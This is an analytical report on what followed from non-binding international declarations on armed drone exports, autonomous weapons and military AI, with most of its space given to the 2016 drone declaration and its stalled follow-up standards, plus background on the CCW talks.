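# Non-binding declarations on armed drones, autonomous weapons and military AI: what followed from them

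## What a political declaration is and how to judge whether it was carried out

A political declaration is a published text in which states set out shared principles or intentions without creating legal obligations. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill used one, the Atlantic Charter of 1941, to state their aims for the postwar world. Since 2016, groups of states have issued non-binding texts on new military technology. These include a 2016 declaration on armed drones, guiding principles on autonomous weapons agreed in 2019, a declaration on military uses of artificial intelligence that the United States launched in 2023, and the closing documents of three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña. The summits on civilian AI that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 have also produced non-binding texts.

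It is usually easy to find out which states endorsed (put their names to) such a text, but much harder to find out what they did next. Fifty-three countries endorsed the drone declaration, according to Rights and Security International's *Joint civil society statement on US-led drone export initiative*. When the US State Department announced the declaration in October 2016, its deputy spokesman Mark Toner called it "an important first step toward comprehensive international standards", according to AIN's aviation news report *U.S., Other Nations Sign Declaration on Armed Drone Exports* (2016). Toner said that talks on specific standards would start the next spring. Ten years later, no such standards have appeared.

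The 2023 declaration on military AI moved faster at first. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that 54 states had endorsed it by March 2024, and that the State Department brought 161 people from 60 countries to a first plenary meeting, which planned three working groups. In December 2025 the United States was one of five states to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2026). Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that the United States also did not attend the first UN-hosted meeting on the subject, in June 2026. The endorsing governments had undertaken to apply a list of safeguards to their own armed forces, but it is hard to establish from public sources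 which of them did so, or whether any did so because of the declaration.

### What makes a text non-binding

Whether a text is legally binding depends on what the states behind it intended. In 2026 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, provisionally adopted a definition of a non-legally binding agreement. It is a written agreement between states or international organisations which, "as such, does not create any rights or obligations" under international law (wording from Santalova, 2026, *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*). The definition includes "as such" because a non-binding text can still matter legally, for instance by helping to show how states understand a treaty they have already joined.

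The simplest evidence that states did not intend a text to be legally binding is a sentence in it to that effect. The Commission's drafting committee treats such a sentence as "normally sufficient", its chair explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026), though other clauses can contradict it. A text's title does not settle whether it is binding, and the International Court of Justice looked beyond the label when it decided the status of a memorandum of understanding between Somalia and Kenya.

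Whether a text is binding depends a good deal on its verbs. For *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway interviewed a US trade official who described the legal check on such texts as an exchange of emails, in which State Department lawyers might ask for "shall" to be changed to "intend to". The negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement similarly kept its emissions targets non-binding by writing "should". All ten measures in the 2023 US-led declaration on military AI are also phrased as things states "should" do.

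A state joins a treaty in stages. Its representative signs, and then the government seeks whatever approval its constitution requires, which in the United States is the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The government then ratifies, and the treaty enters into force once its own conditions are met, often a minimum number of ratifications. From then on, international law limits how a party may withdraw and gives the other parties remedies for a breach. A government endorses a political declaration in one step, by agreeing to appear on a published list. It can do so on the first day or months later, and the US-led declaration grew from 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023 to 54 the following March. Officials sometimes call endorsing states "signatories", as Toner did in 2016, but that term applies to treaties.

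### Why governments choose it

Bradley and colleagues assembled more than three thousand non-binding US agreements and interviewed officials about them. They found that the main attraction of these agreements was flexibility, because the executive can make one on practically any topic without asking Congress. The treaty process has become very slow. The Clinton administration sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, and the Obama administration sent about five. When a House committee asked John Kerry, then secretary of state, why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, he answered that getting treaties through the Senate had become "physically impossible".

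Some of the other reasons for choosing a non-binding text bear directly on weapons. Hathaway notes in the lecture slides *Nonbinding International Agreements* that the form may suit fast-moving technology, that negotiators may want secrecy or speed, and that states can treat the text as the start of a relationship and so take more risks. A defence ministry can endorse a declaration alongside a state whose intentions it doubts, because it owes that state nothing if things go badly.

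States can also leave a political declaration easily, because doing so breaks no legal duty and officials tend to expect less damage to their reputation than from leaving a treaty. A state that endorsed one text in a series can decline to endorse the next. More than 60 countries endorsed the document from the Seoul summit in 2024, but only 40 had endorsed its successor from A Coruña when RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted them.

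Non-binding agreements are less credible, since partners have less reason to rely on a promise that is easy to make and drop. Bradley and colleagues warn against overstating this. International law itself relies heavily on reputation and reciprocity, so non-binding agreements often work much as binding ones do. They cite the 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban on withdrawal from Afghanistan. It was not binding, but President Biden still took its extended deadline seriously because missing it would probably have brought attacks on US troops. The threat of retaliation gave the United States a reason to comply that no court could provide. By contrast, when a state fails to test its military software properly, other endorsing states have no obvious way to respond, or even to notice.

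### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how states and armed groups fight. Attackers must distinguish between military targets and civilians. They must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. These principles are customary law, so they bind every state regardless of which treaties it has joined, and they applied to drones and AI before anyone wrote a declaration about either.

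Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, also requires parties to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. They must do this legal review before fielding the weapon, but the protocol prescribes no procedure and does not require them to publish the result. The United States has not joined the protocol but carries out reviews under its own military rules.

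The US-led declaration neither adds to nor alters any state's legal obligations, as Steene and Jenks (2023) stress in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which published its text with a commentary. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, had worked on the drafting. The declaration does ask for "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" for military AI in general. This may go beyond the treaty duty, since software that only advises a commander may not count as a weapon or a method of warfare. A party to the protocol that reviews ordinary weapons after endorsing the declaration is doing what the protocol already required.

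### Three kinds of technology

A person flies the armed drones at issue in the 2016 declaration from a distance and decides when they fire. The declaration's opening lines, in CNAS's *Joint Declaration for the Export and Subsequent Use of Armed or Strike-Enabled* (2016), cover drones that are armed or carry equipment made solely for delivering weapons. The concern is less about machine judgment than about who can get these drones and how readily they will use them. Article 36's *Approaches to Technology and Policy* (2018) points to drones' ability to stay overhead for long periods and strike without risk to a crew, which may make governments readier to use force.

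An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A munition that circles an area and dives on any radar whose signal matches its stored list would be one example. The operator decides whether and where to launch it, but not what it hits. The legal difficulty is how a person can be held responsible for distinction and proportionality when a machine chooses the target after launch.

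Decision-support AI advises human commanders. It leaves the choice to attack with a person but shapes what that person sees. According to Klare, US forces used one such tool, the Maven Smart System, to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026. Other systems recommend courses of action. Steene and Jenks describe the characteristic danger as automation bias, in which people trust a machine too much and follow its recommendation without exercising their own judgment. A person's approval of a strike may then be only a formality.

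One aircraft can combine a remote pilot, software that proposes targets and a mode in which it attacks alone, so the boundaries between armed drones, autonomous weapons and military AI are less firm than the declarations require. Governments have also given more thought to some of these than to others. When the UN secretary-general asked for views on autonomous weapons in 2024, 73 states replied. Only 31 replied to a similar request about the rest of military AI, and Bruun and colleagues take the gap as a sign that positions on autonomous weapons are more developed.

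### Five outcomes to look for

Follow-through is what endorsing states did after a declaration. It can take five forms, most of which appear in the US-led declaration. Its endorsing states promised to implement the measures, release "appropriate information" about doing so, continue discussions, and refine the measures or add new ones.

Continued meetings are the easiest outcome to verify, because dates, agendas and attendance lists record them. Falling attendance is also informative. But meetings are weak evidence of any further effect, because officials can meet for years without any armed force changing its practices.

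A more detailed standard is a later text that tells officials what the principles require. Article 36 distinguishes declarations from regulations, guidelines and manuals. It describes declarations as broadly worded and leaving states much discretion, and notes that they can lead to more detailed regulations. A fair test is whether an official could use the new text to judge that a particular export or system fails it. The phrase "responsible use" is too general for that, but a list of conditions for approving a sale might be specific enough. A second declaration as general as the first would count as another meeting, not as a more detailed standard.

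Reporting by states means published accounts of what each has done. Useful reports name a rule, an office or a date, and follow a common format so that readers can compare states. A statement that a government "remains committed" to the principles contains no account of what it has done. The word "appropriate" in the US-led declaration lets each state decide how much to disclose, so a state can keep its promise and release very little.

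A state could apply a declaration through a defence ministry directive, an export rule, a training requirement or a procurement clause. A directive is good evidence that the state did so if it was issued after endorsement and cites the declaration or copies a distinctive phrase from it. An earlier directive does not show that the declaration influenced policy.

The fifth outcome is changed conduct, which the other four are meant to produce. Examples would be a refused export, a weapon withdrawn after testing, or a target that a commander rejected because of a new procedure. Evidence has to come from arms-transfer data, parliamentary and judicial inquiries, investigations after strikes, or officials willing to talk. Conduct can change without any of the other outcomes, and a state may adopt an excellent policy that its forces ignore.

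### The selection problem

Even if most endorsing states have policies that match the declaration, it does not follow that the declaration worked. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) showed why in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* They were answering scholars who had noticed that states mostly comply with treaties even when nobody enforces them, and had concluded that enforcement matters little.

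Their reply begins with a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She attends fifteen orchestra concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, although hers rehearse 75 per cent less. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but an orchestra that rarely rehearses will choose easier music. She has to allow for the difficulty of the pieces before she can learn anything from the number of mistakes.

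States choose their agreements in the same way. Governments rarely spend effort negotiating rules they expect to break, so high compliance may only mean that the rules were easy to follow. Downs and colleagues therefore look at an agreement's depth, or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By that measure, some celebrated treaties look shallow. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union cut the number of launchers but allowed total nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent, close to what both sides had planned. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol.

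They add a model of why shallow agreements are common. In their example, two states each start with a 100 per cent tariff, and as the promised cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Deterring cheating on a 5 per cent cut takes two periods of retaliation, and even permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent. A political declaration provides for no retaliation, so on this reasoning states should keep to one only where it requires little of them. The three concede that some arms treaties of the late Cold War made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement, and that the argument "fizzles" if states mostly face problems of coordination rather than temptation.

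Selection affects a political declaration both when states join and when the text is drafted. Joining is voluntary and has no legal consequences, so states that would have to change little have little reason to hesitate. Drafters can also write the text around what they already do. Steene and Jenks acknowledge that the paragraph on minimising unintended bias in military AI derives from an existing US Defense Department principle and is very similar to one that NATO had already adopted. If a NATO member's policy matched that paragraph in 2024, the declaration may have had nothing to do with it.

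In an invented example, fifty states endorse a declaration calling for a certain policy. Forty of them already have it, and four more adopt it in the next few years. Another fifty states, comparable in every relevant way, do not endorse the declaration. Forty of these also have the policy at the start, and three more adopt it over the same period.

| | Endorsing states | Comparable non-endorsing states |
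|---|---|---|
| Had the policy before the declaration | 40 | 40 |
| Adopted it afterwards | 4 | 3 |
| Still without it | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

Counting only endorsing states overstates the declaration's effect. Of the 50 that endorsed, 44 (88 per cent) have the policy, but 40 of those had it before the declaration. Judging by the states that did not endorse, about three of the other four would have adopted it anyway. That leaves one state, or 2 per cent of those that endorsed, and even that one is doubtful. If endorsement made no difference and the seven later adopters fell at random among the twenty states that initially lacked the policy, four or more of them would be endorsing states exactly half the time.

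The answer depends on the comparison group. If none of the fifty outsiders had started with the policy, 3 in 50 would have adopted it, compared with 4 in 10 of the endorsing states that lacked it, and the same arithmetic would attribute about 3.4 adoptions to the declaration instead of one. But such outsiders are a poor comparison, because whatever had kept them from the policy may also have kept them from endorsing.

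The comparison can also understate a declaration's effect. Non-endorsing states may have copied the text without joining it, which would raise the count of three. Some of the forty might have dropped their policies under a new government if the declaration had not made that embarrassing. Detecting this second effect requires finding a state that considered dropping its policy but kept it, and few governments publicize such decisions.

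### When there is no public record

Military practice is often secret, and so are many of the documents that would show a declaration's effects. Governments need not publish legal reviews. Under the US-led declaration, military AI should be transparent and auditable, but only to a state's own "relevant defense personnel". A recent US law requires the government to report and publish significant non-binding agreements, but Hathaway notes that it exempts those made by the Defense Department, the armed services and the intelligence agencies. Bradley and colleagues had to file information requests with more than twenty federal agencies and sue three departments to build their collection.

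A missing record therefore means different things for different outcomes. A standard meant to guide many governments has to circulate among them, and plenary meetings involve too many people to stay secret, so if years of searching turn up no standard or meeting, there very probably was none. If no reports are public, outsiders have in effect received no reporting. The lack of a published national policy is weaker evidence that none exists, because some ministries publish their directives and others classify them. A missing record shows little either way about conduct. For example, a ministry may have abandoned a targeting tool after its lawyers read the declaration, and left no public record of the decision.

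## The 2016 declaration on armed drones and the standards that never appeared

The drone declaration grew out of US policy on selling armed drones. The United States pioneered the weapon and for a time was its only user, according to *Increasing Transparency, Oversight and Accountability of Armed Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2017), a study by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. US strikes on suspected militants in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, away from any conventional battlefield, brought complaints at the UN about civilian deaths and secrecy. In March 2014 Pakistan put a resolution to the Human Rights Council calling on states to keep drone strikes within international law, be open about them and investigate them. It passed by 27 votes to 6. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, according to *Mapping* (2018), a survey by the British campaign group Article 36.

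That summer the US government began confidential talks with other governments on a narrower subject, standards for the sale, transfer and later use of armed drones. The German government gave this date in answer to opposition members of parliament, in the Bundestag's *Haltung der Bundesregierung zu einem verantwortungsbewussten Umgang mit bewaffneten Drohnen* (2016). In February 2015 the United States announced export rules of its own. Officials would decide sales case by case, and armed drones would go only to selected allies. Buyers had to confirm that they would use the aircraft in line with international law, including human rights law, and would not use them to spy unlawfully on their own people. They were also to train their pilots to limit unintended harm.

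A seller with strict rules loses business to competitors with looser ones. In October 2016 David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, wrote in Breaking Defense that Jordan had asked for US drones to use against Islamic State and bought Chinese ones after the Obama administration refused. The United States therefore had a commercial reason as well as a humanitarian one for wanting other exporters to accept similar limits. The German opposition members suspected that a list of agreed norms was meant to widen the circle of customers for US drones. Their government's explanation was that a standard open to outsiders would add something to the existing agreements, because the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, binds only its parties, and export-control groups such as the Missile Technology Control Regime bind only their members.

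The State Department planned to publish a joint declaration and then set up a task force to plan a voluntary code of conduct for exporting and importing countries, according to a *Defense News* story that Nicholas (2016) summarised for the website Executive Gov that September. US diplomats had already circulated a draft in confidence at an Arms Trade Treaty conference in Geneva, according to JD Supra's *Armed Drone Export Control Update*. A British minister told parliament that the foreign secretary had not discussed the text directly with his US counterpart, and that Foreign Office officials had settled it with US officials, as UKPOL's *Kirsten Oswald* (2016) records.

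### The five principles

The declaration, published on 5 October 2016, fits on one page. The endorsing states "recognize" five principles and add that none of these should undermine any state's legitimate interest in making, exporting or acquiring armed drones. The table shows what each principle would require a government to do and whether outsiders could tell if it had done so.

| Principle | What a government would have to do | Could an outsider check? |
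|---|---|---|
| International law, including the law of armed conflict and human rights law, applies to armed drones | Nothing beyond obeying existing law | No new act to check |
| Responsible export is important, in line with existing arms control norms | Export "responsibly", with no criteria given | No |
| Exports should be consistent with existing control regimes, taking into account the buyer's record of keeping its obligations | Consider the buyer's record before approving a sale | Only if the government publishes its reasons |
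| Voluntary transparency about exports is important | Report exports through existing channels | Yes |
| Discussions on international standards should continue | Attend further talks | Yes |

The third principle is the closest the declaration comes to an export rule. A licensing official could apply it by checking whether a prospective buyer has kept its treaties. But the principle only asks governments to take that record "into account", so a government could approve a sale to a buyer with a terrible record and still follow it.

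The fourth principle concerns transparency, which would leave a public record, but it is heavily qualified. The transparency is "voluntary", reporting applies "where appropriate", and governments may have "due regard to national security considerations". An exporter that disclosed nothing could still claim to respect it. In the fifth principle, the endorsing states write that they are "resolved to continue discussions", which Article 36 identified as the only thing in the text resembling an undertaking. The text gives no date, place, chair or interval for the discussions. The promise of meetings in spring 2017 came from the State Department's spokesman at the launch.

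The US rules of 2015 required buyers to make promises about surveillance, training and the lawful use of force, which the seller could later ask about. The 2016 declaration has "subsequent use" in its title, but its only statement about how buyers should behave is that international law applies.

### Who endorsed it

Analysts had doubted that governments would sign up at all, partly because drone-producing countries might see the wording as a restriction, according to Army Times' *White House Rolls Out Armed Drone Declaration*. But 45 states, including the United States, had joined at launch. Greece, Kosovo, Mexico and Norway followed within weeks, and Jensen (2016), in *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade*, put the total at 48 by the end of October.

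Four additions to 45 should make 49, but the list that the German government gave parliament in November has 48. It omits Uruguay, which is on the launch list that CNAS reproduced. The Bundestag's *Internationale Regulierung bewaffneter oder bewaffnungsfähiger Drohnen* (2018) names Uruguay as one of five later additions, with Albania, Denmark, Iraq and Jordan. Either Uruguay dropped out for a while or somebody made a clerical error. The five bring the total to 53, the figure in use by September 2017. *Regulating and Limiting the Proliferation of Armed Drones* (Orozobekova and Finaud, 2020) dates all 53 endorsements to 28 October 2016, but the German lists contradict this.

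Nearly half of the 53 states were members of the European Union, and every EU member except France, Croatia and Cyprus joined. These governments already had to follow common EU rules on arms exports, and most had joined the Arms Trade Treaty. When British members of parliament asked in 2018 what the government was doing about the declaration, the minister replied that Britain already had "a robust set of export controls", as Parallel Parliament's *Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2018) records. The German government listed the national, European and treaty rules under which it already decided on arms exports. For such states the third principle described existing practice. Downs and his colleagues would expect compliance in that situation to be easy and uninformative.

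Most of the main drone exporters did not endorse the declaration. Orozobekova and Finaud name the United States, Israel and China as the three main exporters, and only the United States endorsed it. A Reuters report in the Express Tribune listed France, Israel, Brazil, Russia and China among the states that had not joined at launch. Turkey, Iran, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates are also missing from Article 36's list of all 53 endorsing states.

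Of the nine states that UNIDIR's study lists as having used armed drones in combat by 2017, four endorsed the declaration (the United States, Britain, Nigeria and Iraq) and five did not (Israel, Pakistan, Iran, Azerbaijan and Turkey).

Deptula thought an agreement without Russia and China, the key exporters, could not limit the spread of drones, but China may have been open to some rules. Orozobekova and Finaud cite interviews that the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, held with Chinese military officials. The interviews suggested that Beijing was not necessarily against new rules written for drones, though it disputed parts of what export controls would involve. China also said informally that it would keep to the original 1987 terms of the missile regime. It is unknown whether China would have joined a negotiation on drones, but the United States collected endorsements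 from friendly states first, which left China nothing to negotiate over. However, China was winning customers partly because it attached few conditions to its sales, an advantage that any worthwhile standard would have removed.

### The second stage

The first meeting on detailed standards was due in early 2017. The German government told parliament in November 2016 that the time and place were still open, and a Dutch delegate said at a side event of the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that the Netherlands would host a follow-up. After Donald Trump won the US election, the participating states postponed the meeting until June so that the new administration could settle its policy, National Law Review reported, drawing on *Defense News*. More than 110 State Department posts were empty, including that of the under secretary for arms control and international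 security, whose office would normally have led this work.

The vacancies delayed the work but did not end it. According to Just Security, a US law and policy forum, a small US-led group of states was drafting a more detailed text by September 2017 and may have been consulting others on the margins of that year's Arms Trade Treaty conference. Nobody has published the draft, but Article 36 later listed the reported participants as the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and possibly others.

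In a joint statement of September 2017, Amnesty International's *The development of international standards on the export and subsequent use*, nineteen civil society groups asked the drafters of the standards for "clear commitments (and not just principles)" and a process to review whether states carried them out. On exports, the groups wanted an independent human rights assessment of each importing state, an exchange of information about how buyers used their drones, and a yearly update of the list of controlled equipment. They also asked each endorsing state to set out its national policy on drones in detail and to record casualties. They wanted the drafters to agree on a definition of "responsible use" if they kept the phrase.

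Most of these requests would have turned a principle into a commitment that could be checked. A yearly review of the equipment list, for instance, would have obliged officials to meet every year whether or not their ministers were interested. The groups also objected to the initiative's scope, a problem that better drafting could not fix. They argued that it covered exports and new users, while the harm had come from strikes by states already flying armed drones, above all the United States.

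It is hard to tell whether the drafters took any notice, because they worked in secret. In 2018, German members of parliament asked which meetings their government had attended, who else was there and what the participants had achieved. The government replied that it was taking part in confidential expert consultations and, citing state interest, declined to give details about their content or participants. It did say that the standards were meant to regulate both export and use, and to draw in states bound by neither the export-control groups nor the Arms Trade Treaty. It was also encouraging more states to join the talks.

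Secrecy is normal in arms negotiations and may have made frank discussion easier, but it also meant that very few people knew enough to object if the work slowed down. Few endorsing states showed much public interest. In the First Committee, Ireland welcomed the declaration in 2016 and the Netherlands mentioned its planned meeting. By Article 36's count, no other state referred to the initiative there through 2017.

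### The US policy of April 2018

On 19 April 2018, while the drafting group was still at work, the Trump administration adopted a new drone export policy. According to Orozobekova and Finaud, it aimed to remove barriers to sales of armed and unarmed US drones, help them compete with Chinese ones, and give partner countries easier access where this served shared security aims. It also kept the aim of stopping other states and groups from developing capabilities that would threaten the United States and its allies. Orozobekova and Finaud read the policy as a move away from the Obama administration's restrictive criteria, under pressure from manufacturers who feared losing a growing market to China. In *Weapons of choice?*, a follow-up paper for UNIDIR, Woodhams (2018) likewise found that some states had rolled back national policies meant to address concerns about drone use, and that major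 exporters were loosening their controls.

The policy put the US drafters in an awkward position. Standards modelled on the 2015 rules would have been stricter than US policy, and would have bound US manufacturers but not Chinese ones. If the drafters had followed the new policy instead, they would have set the low bar that critics feared. No official has said this is why the text never appeared, but the new incentives all favoured letting it lapse.

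The talks continued for a time. Eight days after the new policy, the German foreign ministry sent parliament the answer that described the confidential consultations in the present tense. On 13 December 2018 the British minister Alan Duncan told parliament that discussions with a number of countries were continuing and that "it is not yet clear when they will conclude". A second answer the same day, also on Parallel Parliament, described the United States as leading a process to develop "possible" standards, which Britain hoped would fit with existing regimes and attract as much compliance as possible. Duncan spoke of standards on the export of drones, whereas the Germans in April had spoken of export and use. Duncan may have been using shorthand, or the scope may have narrowed.

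Those two answers are the last known official signs of activity. In November 2019 the follow-up process was still opaque and closed to civil society, according to Open Society Foundations' *Armed Drones in Europe* (2019). Orozobekova and Finaud concluded in August 2020 that there had been no real follow-up after Obama left office. Drafting did continue for nearly two years after he left, but it produced nothing that another government could adopt. It ended some time after December 2018, apparently without an announcement.

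By 2026 the declaration was no longer being discussed even in Germany, which had helped with the follow-up. In March that year members of the German parliament put eighteen questions to the government about national and international rules for military AI, drones and loitering munitions, which are single-use weapons that circle before striking. The questions and answers, published in the Bundestag's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), cover the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the REAIM summits, the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms exports and NATO's principles on AI, but do not mention the 2016 declaration.

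### Reporting to the UN Register

The fourth principle can be tested against the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which dates from 1991. Governments voluntarily report their major weapons exports and imports to it. In 2016 a group of governmental experts recommended adding "unmanned combat aerial vehicles" to the register's categories, and the General Assembly adopted the group's recommendations that autumn. The US delegation mentioned drones in the First Committee that year only to note this change.

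The timing makes it hard to separate the declaration's effect from the Register's. A state that began reporting armed drones in 2017 might have done so because it had endorsed the declaration, or because the reporting form now had a place for them. Earlier reports can't serve as a clean baseline because the category was new. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of endorsing and non-endorsing states after 2016. The fourth principle concerns exports, and very few of the 53 endorsing states had armed drones to sell, so the comparison would be between the United States and just two non-endorsing states, China and Israel, which is too few to learn much from.

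In its return for 2017, the United States reported selling two armed drones, one to France and one to the United Arab Emirates, according to Orozobekova and Finaud. France did not arm its drones until December 2019, so the French entry probably refers to an aircraft that could carry weapons but was not yet armed. Neither buyer had endorsed the declaration, and it would not have called on them to report purchases if they had. The US return meets the fourth principle, but it is weak evidence that the declaration influenced US reporting, because the US government had separately supported the change to the Register.

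### Who has armed drones and who sells them

According to UNIDIR's 2017 study, as many as 28 governments had armed drones, out of about 90 with military drones of any kind. The count of 28 is a maximum because it includes European states that had only helped build nEUROn, a demonstrator that no air force was flying operationally. A year later, Woodhams cited studies putting the number at more than 20, and noted that governments keep their programmes secret and sometimes exaggerate what their aircraft can do. Any claim about growth since then has to use the same definition at both dates.

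More countries were making armed drones, although the totals were less clear. Woodhams noted that only a handful of countries had been making large armed drones five years earlier. By 2018 Turkey's air force had received its first home-built armed Anka-S, Russia had announced plans to arm its Orion-E, and Belarus had unveiled a smaller armed model. Pakistan and Iran had shown drones of their own, and the United Arab Emirates had started a programme after the US Congress blocked a sale of Predators in 2002. None of these six countries had endorsed the declaration. Germany, Italy and Spain had endorsed it, and were developing a European drone with France, a non-endorser, with first deliveries planned for 2025.

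China was also moving beyond drone sales to production partnerships. Orozobekova and Finaud describe a production line in Saudi Arabia for up to 300 Wing Loong II drones, and agreements for possible lines in Pakistan and Myanmar. Export rules have much less to regulate once customers can build the drones themselves.

Several endorsing states were among China's customers. Nigeria and Iraq first used Chinese-made armed drones in combat in 2015, before they endorsed the declaration. Jordan bought its Chinese drones after the US refusal and then endorsed a declaration on responsible exports that its supplier had ignored. *Military drones in Europe* (Dorsey and Amaral, 2021) reports that Serbia, an original endorser, took delivery of six Chinese CH-92A combat drones in 2020. None of this breached the text, which expressly protects a state's interest in acquiring drones, but it shows how little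 the declaration required of buyers, who made up most of its supporters.

Other endorsing states moved towards acquiring armed drones or debated it at length. The Dutch government had often said that it wanted its Reapers only for surveillance. In November 2019 the Dutch parliament asked it to look into arming them, and in January 2020 it opened talks with the United States about doing so. Greece announced in December 2019 that it intended to buy armed drones. In a single session, the German parliament rejected a motion to procure armed drones by 526 votes to 69 and a motion to outlaw them by 485 to 54. Dorsey and Amaral trace the German dispute to the protection of troops, the threshold for using force and the example set by US targeted killings. Germany had been debating the issue since 2012, four years before the declaration.

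The best evidence that the declaration changed conduct would be a sale that a government refused because of the third principle. The known refusals came before the declaration. The United States turned down Jordan under its own policy, and after 2018 it was trying to sell more drones.

### Whether a weak text did harm

Rachel Stohl, an arms-trade specialist at the Stimson Center in Washington, made the best-known criticism of the declaration when it came out. She called the effort "both desirable and needed", but thought it set too low a bar for responsible transfer and proper use. Six days before the launch, *Defense News* published an article by her under a headline describing the new draft as more problematic than the original, which suggests that the wording became weaker as the State Department gathered support.

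Article 36 cited her article and made a harsher argument that follows from it. Because the declaration was vaguer than US national rules, it could undermine obligations that states already had. An exporter with a doubtful customer could say that the sale complied with a declaration endorsed by 53 governments, and not mention the stricter rules. A low common standard would then be worse than none, because without it critics could judge the sale against the Arms Trade Treaty or the 2015 US policy. The nineteen civil society groups had the same worry about the follow-up, and asked that it contain nothing weaker than existing law.

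The State Department and governments such as Germany's replied that the declaration was only a first step. The German government told parliament that the declaration did not replace the international standards under discussion and was meant to build momentum for them. On this view, it made sense to start with a short, undemanding text because it brought in states such as Malawi, Paraguay and Sri Lanka that had little to do with drone exports and might later accept something firmer. UNIDIR's researchers, who wanted a fuller process under the UN, also saw the declaration as a sign that more than fifty states were interested in the problem.

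The State Department defended the declaration as a first step, but the value of a first step depends on what follows, and the standards never appeared. That counts heavily against the department's defence, though it does not establish the critics' case. Stohl and the civil society groups predicted harm in 2016 and 2017, before there was time for any to show. The US did loosen its policy substantially in 2018, but competition with China is enough to explain that change, which would very likely have happened without the declaration.

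A weak text can also displace a better one if governments feel they have dealt with the subject, but in this case there was little to displace. Ten states raised drones in the First Committee in 2016 and seven in 2017, and of those seven only Ireland and Portugal had endorsed the declaration. In his 2018 disarmament agenda, the UN secretary-general promised to support states in exploring common standards for armed drones (Article 36, 2018). UNIDIR had proposed a General Assembly resolution to open negotiations on such standards, but Woodhams found little progress towards inclusive talks a year later. Germany funded part of UNIDIR's work and saw it as a complement to the US initiative, with UNIDIR concentrating on oversight and accountability and the Americans on exports.

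Other critics thought the declaration was too strict. Deptula objected to singling out drones, since a piloted Cessna with the same sensors and missiles has the same effect on the ground, and a drone gives lawyers and commanders more time to consider a strike. Lawfare, a US national security law site, published an argument that the declaration would do little to slow the spread of armed drones and might hurt US foreign policy by hindering American exports. The first prediction was correct. The second is hard to reconcile with the declaration's terms, which were looser than the export rules the United States already followed. If anything was reducing US firms' sales in 2016, it was the US export policy of February 2015, which the Trump administration could replace without consulting any of the other 52 endorsing states.

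## Autonomous weapons: from the 2019 guiding principles to the Geneva conference of November 2026

Most of the big drone exporters stayed out of the 2016 declaration, but the main military powers have taken part in the talks on autonomous weapons from the start. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. The parties decide by consensus, so in practice a text passes only if no party objects.

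The convention itself contains little about particular weapons. States add protocols on one type of weapon at a time, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned a weapon before any army had used it, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. Other attempts failed. At a 2006 conference, after five years of work, the parties could not agree on a further protocol on mines (CCW, *Summary Record of the 10th Meeting*, 2008). States that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions wrote their own treaties outside the CCW, in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

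Governments first discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW at informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties hold a review conference about every five years to set the convention's direction. The first decision of the December 2016 conference created a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, according to the CCW's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). The group began work in 2017 and works by consensus. Any party can attend, and most speakers are diplomats.

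Under consensus, delegates have to write text that the least willing government will accept. If most states want to "negotiate" and one will only "consider", the text will say "consider" or something vague enough for both. A state can also hold up a meeting over procedure without opposing its subject. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how, in November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for the parties' annual meeting only if observers' participation was restricted, and the meeting had to continue informally. The next year's meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, a newsletter from the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will. Delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to adopting the report.

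### The eleven guiding principles

The expert group agreed on ten principles in 2018. In 2019 it added another, on how people and machines work together, and the parties to the convention endorsed the full set that November. The principles are not binding, and they have no list of endorsing states because the parties endorsed them as a group. This removes part of the selection problem, since sceptical governments helped to write the text and could not simply stay away.

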